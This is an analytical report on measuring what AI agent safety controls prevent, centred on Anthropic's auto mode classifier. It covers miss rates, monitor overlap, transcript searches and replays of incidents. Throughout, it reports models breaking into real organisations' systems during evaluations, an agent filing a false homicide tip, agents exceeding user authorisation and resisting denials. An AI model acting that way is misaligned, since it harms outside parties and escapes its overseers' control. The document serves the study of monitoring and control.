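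The firm also has to say which actions it is dividing by. In Claude Code, permission rules let an agent read files and edit its own project without consulting the classifier. Suppose the firm's agents took another 300,000 actions of that kind, all harmless. Their rate of harmful attempts would then be one in 4,000 across all actions, but still one in 1,000 across the actions the control reviewed. The firm can use either rate, but if it switches between them, its agents will appear four times safer or more dangerous when their behavior has not changed.

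### Published error rates

The example firm's error rates come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic ran its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents and found a false-block rate of 0.4%. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

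Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30% (by Wilson's method). A firm that faces 100 harmful actions a month should therefore expect between 9 and 30 misses. The false-block rate is much more precise, since 40 false blocks in 10,000 calls give an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

These intervals account only for sampling error. Anthropic gathered the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect. The false-block rate is accurate only if the employees' ordinary traffic was harmless. If ten of the 10,000 calls were harmful and the classifier stopped eight of them, the true false-block rate would be closer to 0.3%.

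Both rates also depend on how cautious the control is. Anthropic's classifier starts with a fast yes-or-no filter that errs toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons through the case and makes the final decision. On its own, the fast filter blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. At the example firm, the filter alone would produce about 8,600 denials a month, nearly 18 times as many as the full classifier, but it would stop only about ten more harmful actions. A count of denials would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of using the filter alone.

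In August 2026 Anthropic published newer miss rates, all measured on planted or synthetic actions. The classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands that a research vendor had planted in a study of human approvers, a miss rate of 11%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

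Part of that fall comes from attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, so Anthropic could have adjusted the classifier to them. On a separate set that Apollo withheld from Anthropic, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new rate would be about 8%, so the improvement seems to be real.

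Anthropic warns against using the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak points and were more malicious than anything its models would do unprompted. The 17% from March therefore remains the most relevant figure for an ordinary firm, even though the sample was tiny and the classifier has since changed. Anthropic gave no new false-block rate in August, so an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from blocking more actions of every kind.

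### Denials in one session out of ten

Anthropic cites denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions as evidence of "real work," a claim that can now be tested. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) attributes the figure to a Gusto team's own analysis of session transcripts.

If no agent at Gusto ever attempted anything harmful, and the classifier independently blocked each harmless action at the published rate of 0.4%, the chance that a session with *n* reviewed actions contained no denial would be 0.996ⁿ. A session with 26 reviewed actions would then have a 10% chance of at least one denial, so blocks on harmless actions alone would produce Gusto's figure at that session length. With 100 reviewed actions, a third of sessions would include a denial.

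Gusto's sessions may be shorter or longer than 26 reviewed actions, and false blocks are unlikely to be independent, because agents retry and some kinds of work repeatedly trigger the same rule. If false blocks always came in pairs, a session would need about 52 reviewed actions to have the same 10% chance. In sessions of a plausible length, false blocks alone would be expected to produce a figure of about 10%, so the figure isn't evidence of useful blocking, though it doesn't prove that Gusto's denials were mistakes either.

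The same article has slightly better evidence. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that when the classifier stopped him, the agent had been drifting from his original request. This is the right kind of evidence because the engineer is judging what the classifier blocked, but it comes from one satisfied user in a vendor's customer story.

Gusto logs every denial, so it could easily estimate the share that are correct by having two people grade 100 drawn at random. If 17 were correct, the share for all its denials would probably lie between 11% and 26%.

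### Auditing the actions that a control allowed

Misses are harder to estimate because they are among the 99,517 actions that the example firm's control allowed. The obvious approach is to review a random sample of those actions. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 and find nothing harmful.

That result still allows for many misses. If a share *q* of the allowed actions is harmful, the chance that 2,000 random ones are all harmless is (1 − *q*)²⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when *q* is about 0.15%, so the audit rules out only higher shares at 95% confidence. Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* when *n* checks find nothing. The firm allowed 99,517 actions, so a clean audit is compatible with as many as 149 misses in the month, almost nine times the true number.

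With 17 misses among the allowed actions, a sample of 2,000 contains a third of a miss on average, so the audit would find no misses in about seven months out of ten. To rule out more than 17 misses, the reviewers would have to check over 16,000 actions without finding a miss, which would take about 270 hours at one minute each. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful action they check. If they overlook three in ten, the limit of 149 rises to about 213.

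The rule also applies to tests in which every attack fails. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent succeeded against three of its models running in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs, which ran the test, used 72 scenarios ten times each. In the extreme case where repeating a scenario always gives the same result, there were effectively 72 independent attempts, and the limit is about 4%.

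Auditors can find many more misses by sampling where they are likely, such as among the actions that the fast filter in Anthropic's two-stage design flagged and the slower check then released. At the published error rates, the example firm would have about 8,100 of these actions in a month, including about ten of its 17 misses. A random 2,000 from this group would contain two or three misses on average, compared with a third of one in a random 2,000 from all actions. If the reviewers found three, they would estimate about 12 in the group.

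The other 91,400 or so allowed actions would still contain about seven misses, so the firm should also draw a smaller sample from them. It has to estimate the misses in each group separately and then add the two estimates. If it pooled the samples, the overall miss rate would look far too high.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A reviewer who reads only the command would probably make the same mistake, so the audit should show the user's exact request next to the command.

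### Comparing two monitors

If the firm has a second monitor, it can estimate the number of missed harmful actions from how much the two monitors' detections overlap. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, using a method called *capture-recapture*. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

Suppose the second monitor reads the month's logs afterwards, without access to the classifier's verdicts, and reviewers confirm that it found 60 harmful actions. Fifty of them are among the 83 harmful actions that the classifier blocked, so the second monitor found about 60% of those 83. If it found the same share of *all* harmful actions, the total is about 100 (83 × 60 / 50). The monitors together found 93 different harmful actions, so both missed about seven.

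The estimate is reliable only if the monitors err independently. If there were another 30 harmful actions that neither monitor could recognise, the counts of 83, 60 and 50 would not change, and the estimate would stay at 100 although the true total would be 130. A milder form of this problem is almost unavoidable, because some harmful actions are blatant enough for any monitor to catch while others are subtle, and it makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if one monitor specialises in payments and the other in leaked data, because few of their finds will overlap.

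The standard uncertainty formula gives a margin of about seven either way, but it doesn't account for shared blind spots, so the firm should treat 100 as a probable minimum.

Two monitors are more likely to fail on different actions if they read different inputs. Anthropic's auto mode classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's reasoning, which other monitors do read. In an assessment of 9 September 2026, Anthropic tested several monitors on records of three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security evaluations. The auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three. New monitors that read the model's reasoning would have caught two and missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. Three incidents are far too few for an estimate, but they show that which incidents a monitor catches can depend heavily on its inputs.

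Testers can also measure a monitor by planting a known number of harmful actions, as in Apollo's attacks, so that they know the total. But the result describes only the planted actions, which are limited to those someone thought of.

### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic's searches in 2026 show how long misses can stay hidden. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began looking for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

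The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out in a letter that this incident went undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught it. The objection is fair, since another company's problem prompted the search, and the time it took to find the incidents therefore depended on events outside Anthropic.

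Anthropic's search, which relied on an AI agent to look through the runs, also missed a set of transcripts from other runs that had internet access. The company found them in August while preparing material for METR, which is now investigating the incidents independently. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

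The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check, much like finding planted ones, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about once in 16 tries. Anthropic also designed the search after it knew what those incidents looked like, which makes them easier to find than incidents of an unfamiliar kind.

Dividing the four incidents by 481 million would give a misleading incident rate, because Anthropic deliberately made the search broad, and in many of those transcripts a model probably had no opportunity to reach an outside system. The 141,006 runs in the July review are a better denominator, since Anthropic believed that a model could have obtained internet access in them. Six of those runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. This rate still combines different models and tasks, and the affected runs all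 took place in environments built by one outside partner.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted the false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 through a police website about unsolved homicides. The tip went undetected for 72 days, which shows how much detection depends on what people search for. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after finding it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police website had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

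The model had been carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not prohibit submitting forms. A search for broken rules might therefore have missed the tip. A search for signs of internet access might also have missed it, because this test was supposed to use live websites.

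Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* attributes the discovery to the transcript review that began in July. Anthropic disclosed the tip in October along with several other unintended actions on outside websites, some run by government agencies. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the company described their real-world impact as minimal. This doesn't contradict the September statement, which was about incidents of similar or worse severity, but it would have been wrong to take that statement to mean that nothing else had happened.

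Firms learn of some misses only from outsiders. In September 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that independent researchers had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed the incident. A firm should therefore record complaints and outside reports alongside its audits, and note how it learned of each miss. If outsiders find most of the misses, the firm's own monitoring is weak.

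A log can also be empty because the control was switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap on the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models. Those conversations add nothing to a count of denials, so the count can't distinguish them from harmless ones. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist. The example firm should report what share of its agents' actions the control reviewed, and treat an unexpected count of zero as a possible fault.

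### When prevented harm and actual harm rise together

Even an accurate count of prevented harmful actions can be misleading. Suppose the example firm's agents start to attempt 200 harmful actions a month instead of 100, and the classifier still blocks the same share of them. It now blocks 166 and misses 34. The table compares this with other changes, again using invented figures.

| What changed | Harmful attempts | Prevented | Missed | False blocks | All denials |
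|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 483 |
| Agents attempt twice as much harm | 200 | 166 | 34 | 399 | 565 |
| Agents do twice as much work of the same kind | 200 | 166 | 34 | 799 | 965 |
| Agents attempt half as much harm | 50 | 41 or 42 | 8 or 9 | 400 | about 441 |
| Classifier improves and misses only 10% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 400 | 490 |

In the second row, the classifier prevents twice as many harmful actions, but twice as many also get through, so the firm is less safe than before. The share of denials that are correct rises from 17% to 29%. A manager who sees only that share and the number of prevented actions would conclude that the classifier has become more valuable and more accurate. It is stopping more harm than before, and the firm needs it more if the agents really are more dangerous.

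If the firm switches to a model that attempts half as many harmful actions, the classifier prevents only half as many, and a budget based on that count would shrink. If the team that maintains the classifier is judged by the count, it has a reason to prefer agents that attempt more harm, or at least not to suggest a simple correction to the agents' instructions that would end a recurring mistake.

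The real improvement in the classifier in the last row raises the prevented total and the number of denials by only seven each. Random monthly variation could easily hide that increase. If harmful attempts arrive at random, a monthly total of around 83 will commonly vary by about nine in either direction, and by more when agents retry.

The firm can separate these cases by publishing the number of reviewed actions, the estimated rate of harmful attempts and the estimated miss rate together, and by recording every change of model or classifier. It can also run a fixed set of test actions through each new version of the classifier. If the new version blocks more of the harmful actions and no more of the harmless ones, the classifier has improved, regardless of what the agents attempted that month.

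### California's count of disengagements

Under rules from 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report their *disengagements* every year, along with the miles they had driven. A disengagement occurred when the self-driving mode shut off because the technology had failed, or when the test driver had to take over to keep the car safe. A disengagement resembles a blocked action because a safeguard intervened and nobody knows for certain what would have happened otherwise.

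Unlike many counts of blocked actions, the disengagement count had a denominator, miles driven, so journalists and companies divided miles by disengagements and ranked the results. For 2019, Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,000. Baidu ranked above Waymo after driving less than a tenth as far. Because Baidu had only six disengagements, its true rate could plausibly have been between one every 8,000 miles and one every 49,000, a range that includes Waymo's rate.

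A larger sample would not have made the ranking fair. Miles on a quiet suburban road aren't comparable with miles in central San Francisco, and each company had to judge for itself whether safety had required a takeover. A cautious driver who took over early made the car look worse. A company could improve its ranking by choosing easy roads or by encouraging its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would make the test more dangerous. The reports also covered only testing, so they left out miles driven in commercial service, which mattered most to passengers.

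In April 2025 the department proposed replacing the disengagement report. Companies would instead report system failures that affect driving, cars getting stuck on the road, and hard braking. These events depend more on what the car did than on how nervous the test driver was. Regulators would still need to know how many miles the cars drove and on what kind of road. A count of hard braking would also combine braking caused by the car's mistakes with braking for a child who ran into the street.

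## Estimating what would have happened without the control

The example firm's reviewers have confirmed that 83 of the month's denials stopped harmful actions, but they still don't know how much harm the classifier prevented. Some of those actions would have failed anyway, a person might have refused others, and backups might have undone part of the damage. The firm can't rerun the month without the classifier, so it has to estimate what would have happened. Statisticians call this unobserved alternative a *counterfactual*.

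### Choosing the baseline

Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack an agent in auto mode with each of three Anthropic models, and none succeeded. But the models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode. Anthropic reports that when its latest models ran with permission checks bypassed, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had only about two to prevent.

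Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its coding agent, Codex. With full access and no review, 19.03% succeeded, compared with 5.83% under Codex's automatic review. Over 720 attempts, the review stopped about 95 attacks from succeeding, far more than auto mode did, although it also let more through. Anthropic commissioned the test and OpenAI has since updated its review, so these figures are a poor guide to which product is safer today. But they show why evaluators need to test a system without its control before claiming that the control prevented much.

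The most useful baseline is whatever the firm would rely on without the classifier. For many Claude Code sessions, that is closer to no control than to a person approving each action. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

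### Multiplying through the remaining barriers

The method that takes the least effort requires only the record of a blocked action and some knowledge of the firm's systems. An analyst lists everything else that would have had to go wrong for the action to cause harm, estimates how likely each of those events was, and multiplies the probabilities.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a far more elaborate version in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close reported events came to *core damage* (a reactor's fuel overheating for lack of cooling). According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a review group recommended in 1978 that the agency analyse real events for signs of how a serious accident might develop. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, an inquiry called for similar analysis across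 the industry, and the NRC then set up the programme.

The analysts use an *event tree*, which starts with a disturbance to the plant, such as a loss of outside electricity, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. They map the failures they observed onto the accident sequences in a risk model (NRC, 1999). *An interpretation of accident precursor data* describes how additional events could complete the accident scenario. The analysts treat the observed failures as given and assign probabilities to the further failures that core damage would have required. Adding up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage gives the *conditional core damage probability*, which is the probability of core damage given what had already happened.

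When safety equipment is broken but nothing disturbs the plant, the analysts calculate how much the broken equipment raised the probability of core damage while it was out of service. If a plant has both a disturbance and broken equipment, they do both calculations and use the higher result.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* classifies an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, an important precursor if it is at least one in 10,000, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The threshold for a disturbance can be higher than one in a million at some plants, which excludes routine reactor shutdowns with no loss of safety equipment.

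Full analysis takes time, so the NRC reserves it for a minority of events. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 165 event reports for 2024. Initial screening removed 141, leaving 24 for analysis as potential precursors. The example firm could similarly screen its 40 episodes and fully analyze only those that could have caused serious loss.

Events that pass the threshold differ greatly in their probability of core damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, of which 262 had a core-damage probability above one in a million. Three exceeded one in ten, so together they account for at least 0.3 expected core-damage accidents. The 236 that did not exceed one in 1,000 account for less than 0.15 combined. Counting precursors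 would give each of those 236 the same weight as each of the three worst.

### A blocked database deletion

Suppose the example firm's classifier blocks an agent's command to delete a customer database. The analyst estimates three probabilities, all invented here.

| What would still have had to happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent's credentials were valid for the deletion | 0.6 |
| No later check stopped the command | 0.5 |
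| The backups failed | 0.1 |

Without the block, the deletion had a 30% chance of running and, if it ran, a 10% chance of causing permanent data loss. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of permanent loss. There was also a 27% chance that the deletion would have run and staff would have restored the data from backup, and a 70% chance that the database would have survived untouched. Recording the block as "one customer database saved" would overstate the chance of permanent loss more than thirtyfold.

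The analyst can often replace a guess with a fact. If the identity system confirms that the credentials were valid, the 0.6 becomes 1 and the chance of permanent loss rises to 5%. If the credentials had expired, the chance of permanent loss falls to zero. The analyst should also include any barrier that was down that day, whatever the reason. The NRC counts equipment that was out for testing or maintenance, even when nobody was at fault.

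The 3% is the estimated risk without the classifier, so it is the right figure for estimating what the classifier contributed. The estimated risk the firm still faces from each such attempt is 3% multiplied by the classifier's 17% miss rate, or about 0.5%.

Multiplication gives the right answer only if each probability accounts for the steps before it. Suppose the credentials that could delete the database could also delete its backups. The chance of losing the backups, given valid credentials and no intervention by a later check, might then be 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the overall chance of permanent loss would be 15%. In the NRC's programme, analysis of real events reveals such shared causes of failure, which helps to improve the risk models.

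The inputs are also uncertain. If two out of 20 test restorations failed, the backups' true failure rate could plausibly be from 3% to 30%. With ranges of 0.4 to 0.8 for the credentials, 0.3 to 0.7 for the missing check and 0.05 to 0.2 for the backups, the result could be anything from 0.6% to 11%. The firm should report this range as well as the 3%.

The NRC's method for broken equipment can reveal a danger that doesn't appear in the log of blocked actions. Suppose the firm's backups silently fail for ten days, during which its agents would typically attempt two database deletions. The classifier misses 17% of these, and the first two probabilities remain 0.6 and 0.5. The backups' failure probability rises from 0.1 to 1, which increases the expected number of permanent losses by 2 × 0.17 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.09. That is three times the 0.03 that the firm assigned to the blocked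 deletion, and it applies even if no agent attempted a deletion during those ten days. The firm should count from the day the backups stopped working, even if nobody noticed until later.

Barrier chains take perhaps an hour per episode. Their main weakness is that the analyst has to think of every route to harm. An analyst who does not know that the agent can reach the backups, for example, will get an estimate that is too low.

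### Simulating what would have happened next

Simulation replaces some of the analyst's guesses with a model of how events would have unfolded. Waymo simulated what would have happened after each takeover by its test drivers if the driver had not intervened.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, mostly in 2019 and almost all with a test driver on board. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, and the simulations predicted another 29 that the test drivers had prevented, for a total of 47. Eight of the 47 were severe enough to set off an airbag, or would have been, and the researchers expected none to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

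These 29 contacts are much better evidence than a count of takeovers, because they exclude cases where the driver intervened unnecessarily. But they are still predictions. Another driver might have braked or swerved to avoid the Waymo car, so the company had to model other people's reactions as well as its own software. Waymo also built both the car's software and the simulation, so both could contain the same mistakes.

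Waymo now operates enough driverless cars to compare their actual crashes with a human benchmark. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) did this for 56.7 million driverless miles, comparing crashes per million miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. The benchmark has to account for differences in roads and for minor human crashes that nobody reports to the police. This comparison cannot be used to assess any single near miss, but it does not depend on a simulation of what each car would have done. It requires a huge number of miles, and the company can gather that evidence only by exposing the public to whatever risk remains.

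### Replaying Anthropic's own incidents

A firm can also replay a known incident through a control that was not running at the time. Anthropic's statements about the three break-ins during its security evaluations show why this test is better than a general assurance that the control would have worked. The models ran without the safeguards on its released products because the evaluations were meant to measure what the models could do.

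On 30 July, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified", but it described no test of this claim. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported the claim the same week. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, acknowledged that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Few barriers remained when that configuration failed.

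On 9 September, Anthropic published tests on the three incidents. The tests covered its cyber classifiers, which block users from getting help with hacking, the auto mode classifier, and an offline monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards.

| Control | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked | Would have blocked | Would have blocked |
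| Auto mode classifier | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions; probably would have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Would have flagged the incident, largely because the model wrote about the harm |

The cyber classifiers support the July claim, but they would have stopped the entire exercise, including the legitimate part. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a few thousand words), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic tested them on the models' actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic does not run these classifiers or auto mode in security evaluations because they flag too much.

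The auto mode percentages are not probabilities of preventing the harm. The later actions in each transcript happened because nothing had blocked the earlier ones. After a denial, the model might have tried something similar, changed its approach or given up. To explore what the model would have done, Anthropic resampled the transcripts by running it again from the point of a denial.

In these limited tests, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was denied again, so Anthropic believes that auto mode would have been broadly successful. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target and went back to gathering information. The internal research model rarely continued its attack after a denial, but auto mode denied so few of its actions that Anthropic could not count on it to prevent the harm. The offline monitor might have alerted staff to an attack, but it could not have stopped a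 command from running.

Rerunning an event many times can also correct a conclusion drawn from a single outcome. The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. In September, Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions per run, and it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. The original outcome may have been lucky, although the model might have stopped in more of the runs if they had continued past ten actions.

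Anthropic used the same technique to estimate what a missing safeguard might have done. In July it suggested that a clear statement of the exercise's limits might have prevented the incidents. In September it inserted a reminder of those limits shortly before Mythos 5's harmful actions. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs, but when three of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. A firm would therefore probably be far too optimistic if it assumed that a warning at the start of a long task had a 90% chance of working.

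The result of a replay also depends on where it starts. When Anthropic started Claude Opus 5, a newer model, at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its attack, Opus 5 declined to proceed in every run. It almost always proceeded when started at a chosen point in the internal research model's transcript. The claim that the newer model "would have prevented the incident" would therefore hold only for the first transcript.

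Replays mainly require computing time and complete transcripts. However, someone has to make up the responses that the system would have received from outside. Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate the results of commands, and relied heavily on other models to classify what happened. Replays also unfairly favour controls developed after the incident. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but it had built them in response to these incidents. Their performance on an unfamiliar kind of incident would be more informative.

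### Releasing a random few

Payment companies have a more direct way to find out what their controls prevent. They let a small random share of suspicious charges through and learn from cardholders' later complaints which were fraudulent, so no reviewer has to guess. Michael Manapat, then at Stripe, explained the method in a talk called *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*.

The company does not have to release every kind of charge at the same rate. If it releases a charge with probability *p*, that charge represents 1/*p* similar ones. The estimated number of fraudulent charges among all those that the filter flagged is:

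Σ *y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

The sum covers the released charges. For each one, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the charge proved fraudulent and 0 otherwise, and *p*ᵢ is the probability with which the company released it. To estimate money instead of a count, the company can replace the 1 with the amount it lost on that charge.

Suppose the example firm also screens card payments, and its fraud filter flags 10,000 charges in one month. These charges are separate from the 100,000 agent actions.

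| Group of flagged charges | Flagged | Released | Fraudulent among released | Estimated fraudulent in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 30 | 30 / 0.01 = 3,000 |
| Lower risk | 6,000 | 300 (5%) | 60 | 60 / 0.05 = 1,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 340 | 90 | 4,200 |

The firm estimates that 42% of the flagged charges were fraudulent, plus or minus about six percentage points. Without the weights, the estimate would be 26% (90 of the 340 released charges), because the firm released less suspicious charges more often. Of the estimated 4,200 fraudulent charges, 90 went through in the experiment, so the filter stopped about 4,110. By the same estimate, the filter turned away about 5,500 honest payments.

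This is strong evidence because the company chose at random which charges to let through. The method works for payments because each loss is limited to roughly the amount of the charge, the company can cover it, and fraud usually comes to light within a few months. The company must also keep its release rule secret, since a thief who knew that one charge in 20 would get through could keep trying.

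Most of these conditions don't hold for AI agents. If the example firm released 5% of its 483 denied actions, about 24 would run, and around four of those would be harmful. One might publish customer data or delete another team's work. The firm would get an estimate of about 83 harmful actions, plus or minus about 70. Its reviewers can get a much better estimate by reading the denials, without letting any of the actions run.

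A firm should not randomly release an action that is irreversible, could cause very large losses or could harm people who have not agreed to the experiment. Anthropic's classifier has a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, that it should never approve. Those actions have a release probability of zero, so weighting the released actions cannot account for them. A firm can therefore use random release to measure only the less serious actions that a classifier prevents.

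It may still be reasonable to let some denied actions run when the firm can easily undo them, such as deleting temporary files or rearranging a draft document. For more dangerous actions, the firm could pick denied commands at random and run them on a sealed copy of its systems. This would show whether the credentials worked and whether a later check stopped the command, two of the probabilities the analyst had to guess for the database deletion. It would not show whether a stranger would have opened a leaked file.

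### Giving people and the classifier the same commands

If the realistic alternative to a classifier is a human approver, the firm can show both the same set of commands and count those each would stop. This compares them on equally hard cases without running anything dangerous.

Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Each worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. At some point, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier.

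| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%), and the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers would have stopped 137 of those 937 anyway, so the classifier prevented 800 harmful actions that human review would have missed. The testers also stopped six commands that the classifier allowed, which brings the classifier's net gain over human review to 794. The 95% margin of sampling error is about 28 commands either way.

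The 794 applies to a classifier that *replaces* the human approver. Other arrangements give different results.

| What changes | Additional dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| A classifier replaces no control at all | 937 |
| A classifier joins a human approver | 800 |
| A classifier replaces a human approver | 794 |
| A human approver joins a classifier | 6 |

People stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed. If the same rates held at the example firm, a human approver would have stopped about 12 of the 83 prevented harmful actions and one of the 17 misses. The classifier would therefore have stopped about 70 more harmful actions than the approver. If each of those had the same 3% chance of permanent loss as the database deletion, the classifier would have prevented about two more permanent losses in the month.

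The baseline set by human approvers shifts during a session because they get tired. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A firm whose staff see five prompts a day should therefore expect a smaller gain from the classifier than one whose staff see a hundred. Rejection rates also vary with the kind of request. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits, so approvers who review one plan at the start may be much more careful than those who review every command.

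The planted command also does little to test the classifier's main weakness in real use, which is misjudging what the user has agreed to. The command was clearly dangerous, and the tester had not asked for anything like it. This may be one reason the classifier missed a smaller share of the planted commands (11%) than of the real harmful actions in Anthropic's earlier sample (17%).

The paid testers also had no codebase or customers of their own to lose. Engineers might read a command more carefully if it could delete their own work, or less carefully after approving similar commands for months. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this study. That rate matters because an approver who refused everything would have blocked all 1,053. The study is good evidence that the classifier recognises blatantly dangerous commands far more reliably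 than people clicking through prompts, but it does not justify using the 794 as a forecast for real work.

### Comparing real sessions

To find out whether the classifier reduces harm in ordinary use, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity grade of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

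Unrequested harm at grade 7 or above appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested. These sessions involved real users working on real projects, unlike those in the study of paid testers. If the two groups were otherwise alike, auto mode would have prevented about 62% of the serious harm that occurred under manual approval.

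But the groups may differ in ways that produce the gap. Both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. In this invented example, the two modes are equally dangerous and the systems flag every harmful session.

| Invented example | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
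| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The percentages match Anthropic's exactly, although auto mode prevents nothing extra here. This could happen if, for instance, a classifier denial made the safety systems more likely to flag a harmless session. The bias could also hide part of auto mode's benefit. Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt by publishing, for each mode, the total number of sessions, the number flagged, and the number of harmful sessions found in a random sample of the unflagged ones.

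Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends manual review of the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users were already doing this in May and June, most of the riskiest work would have been in the manual group. That group would then show more serious harm even if both modes were equally good at preventing it. Auto mode users, though, might have given their agents longer tasks with more chances to go wrong.

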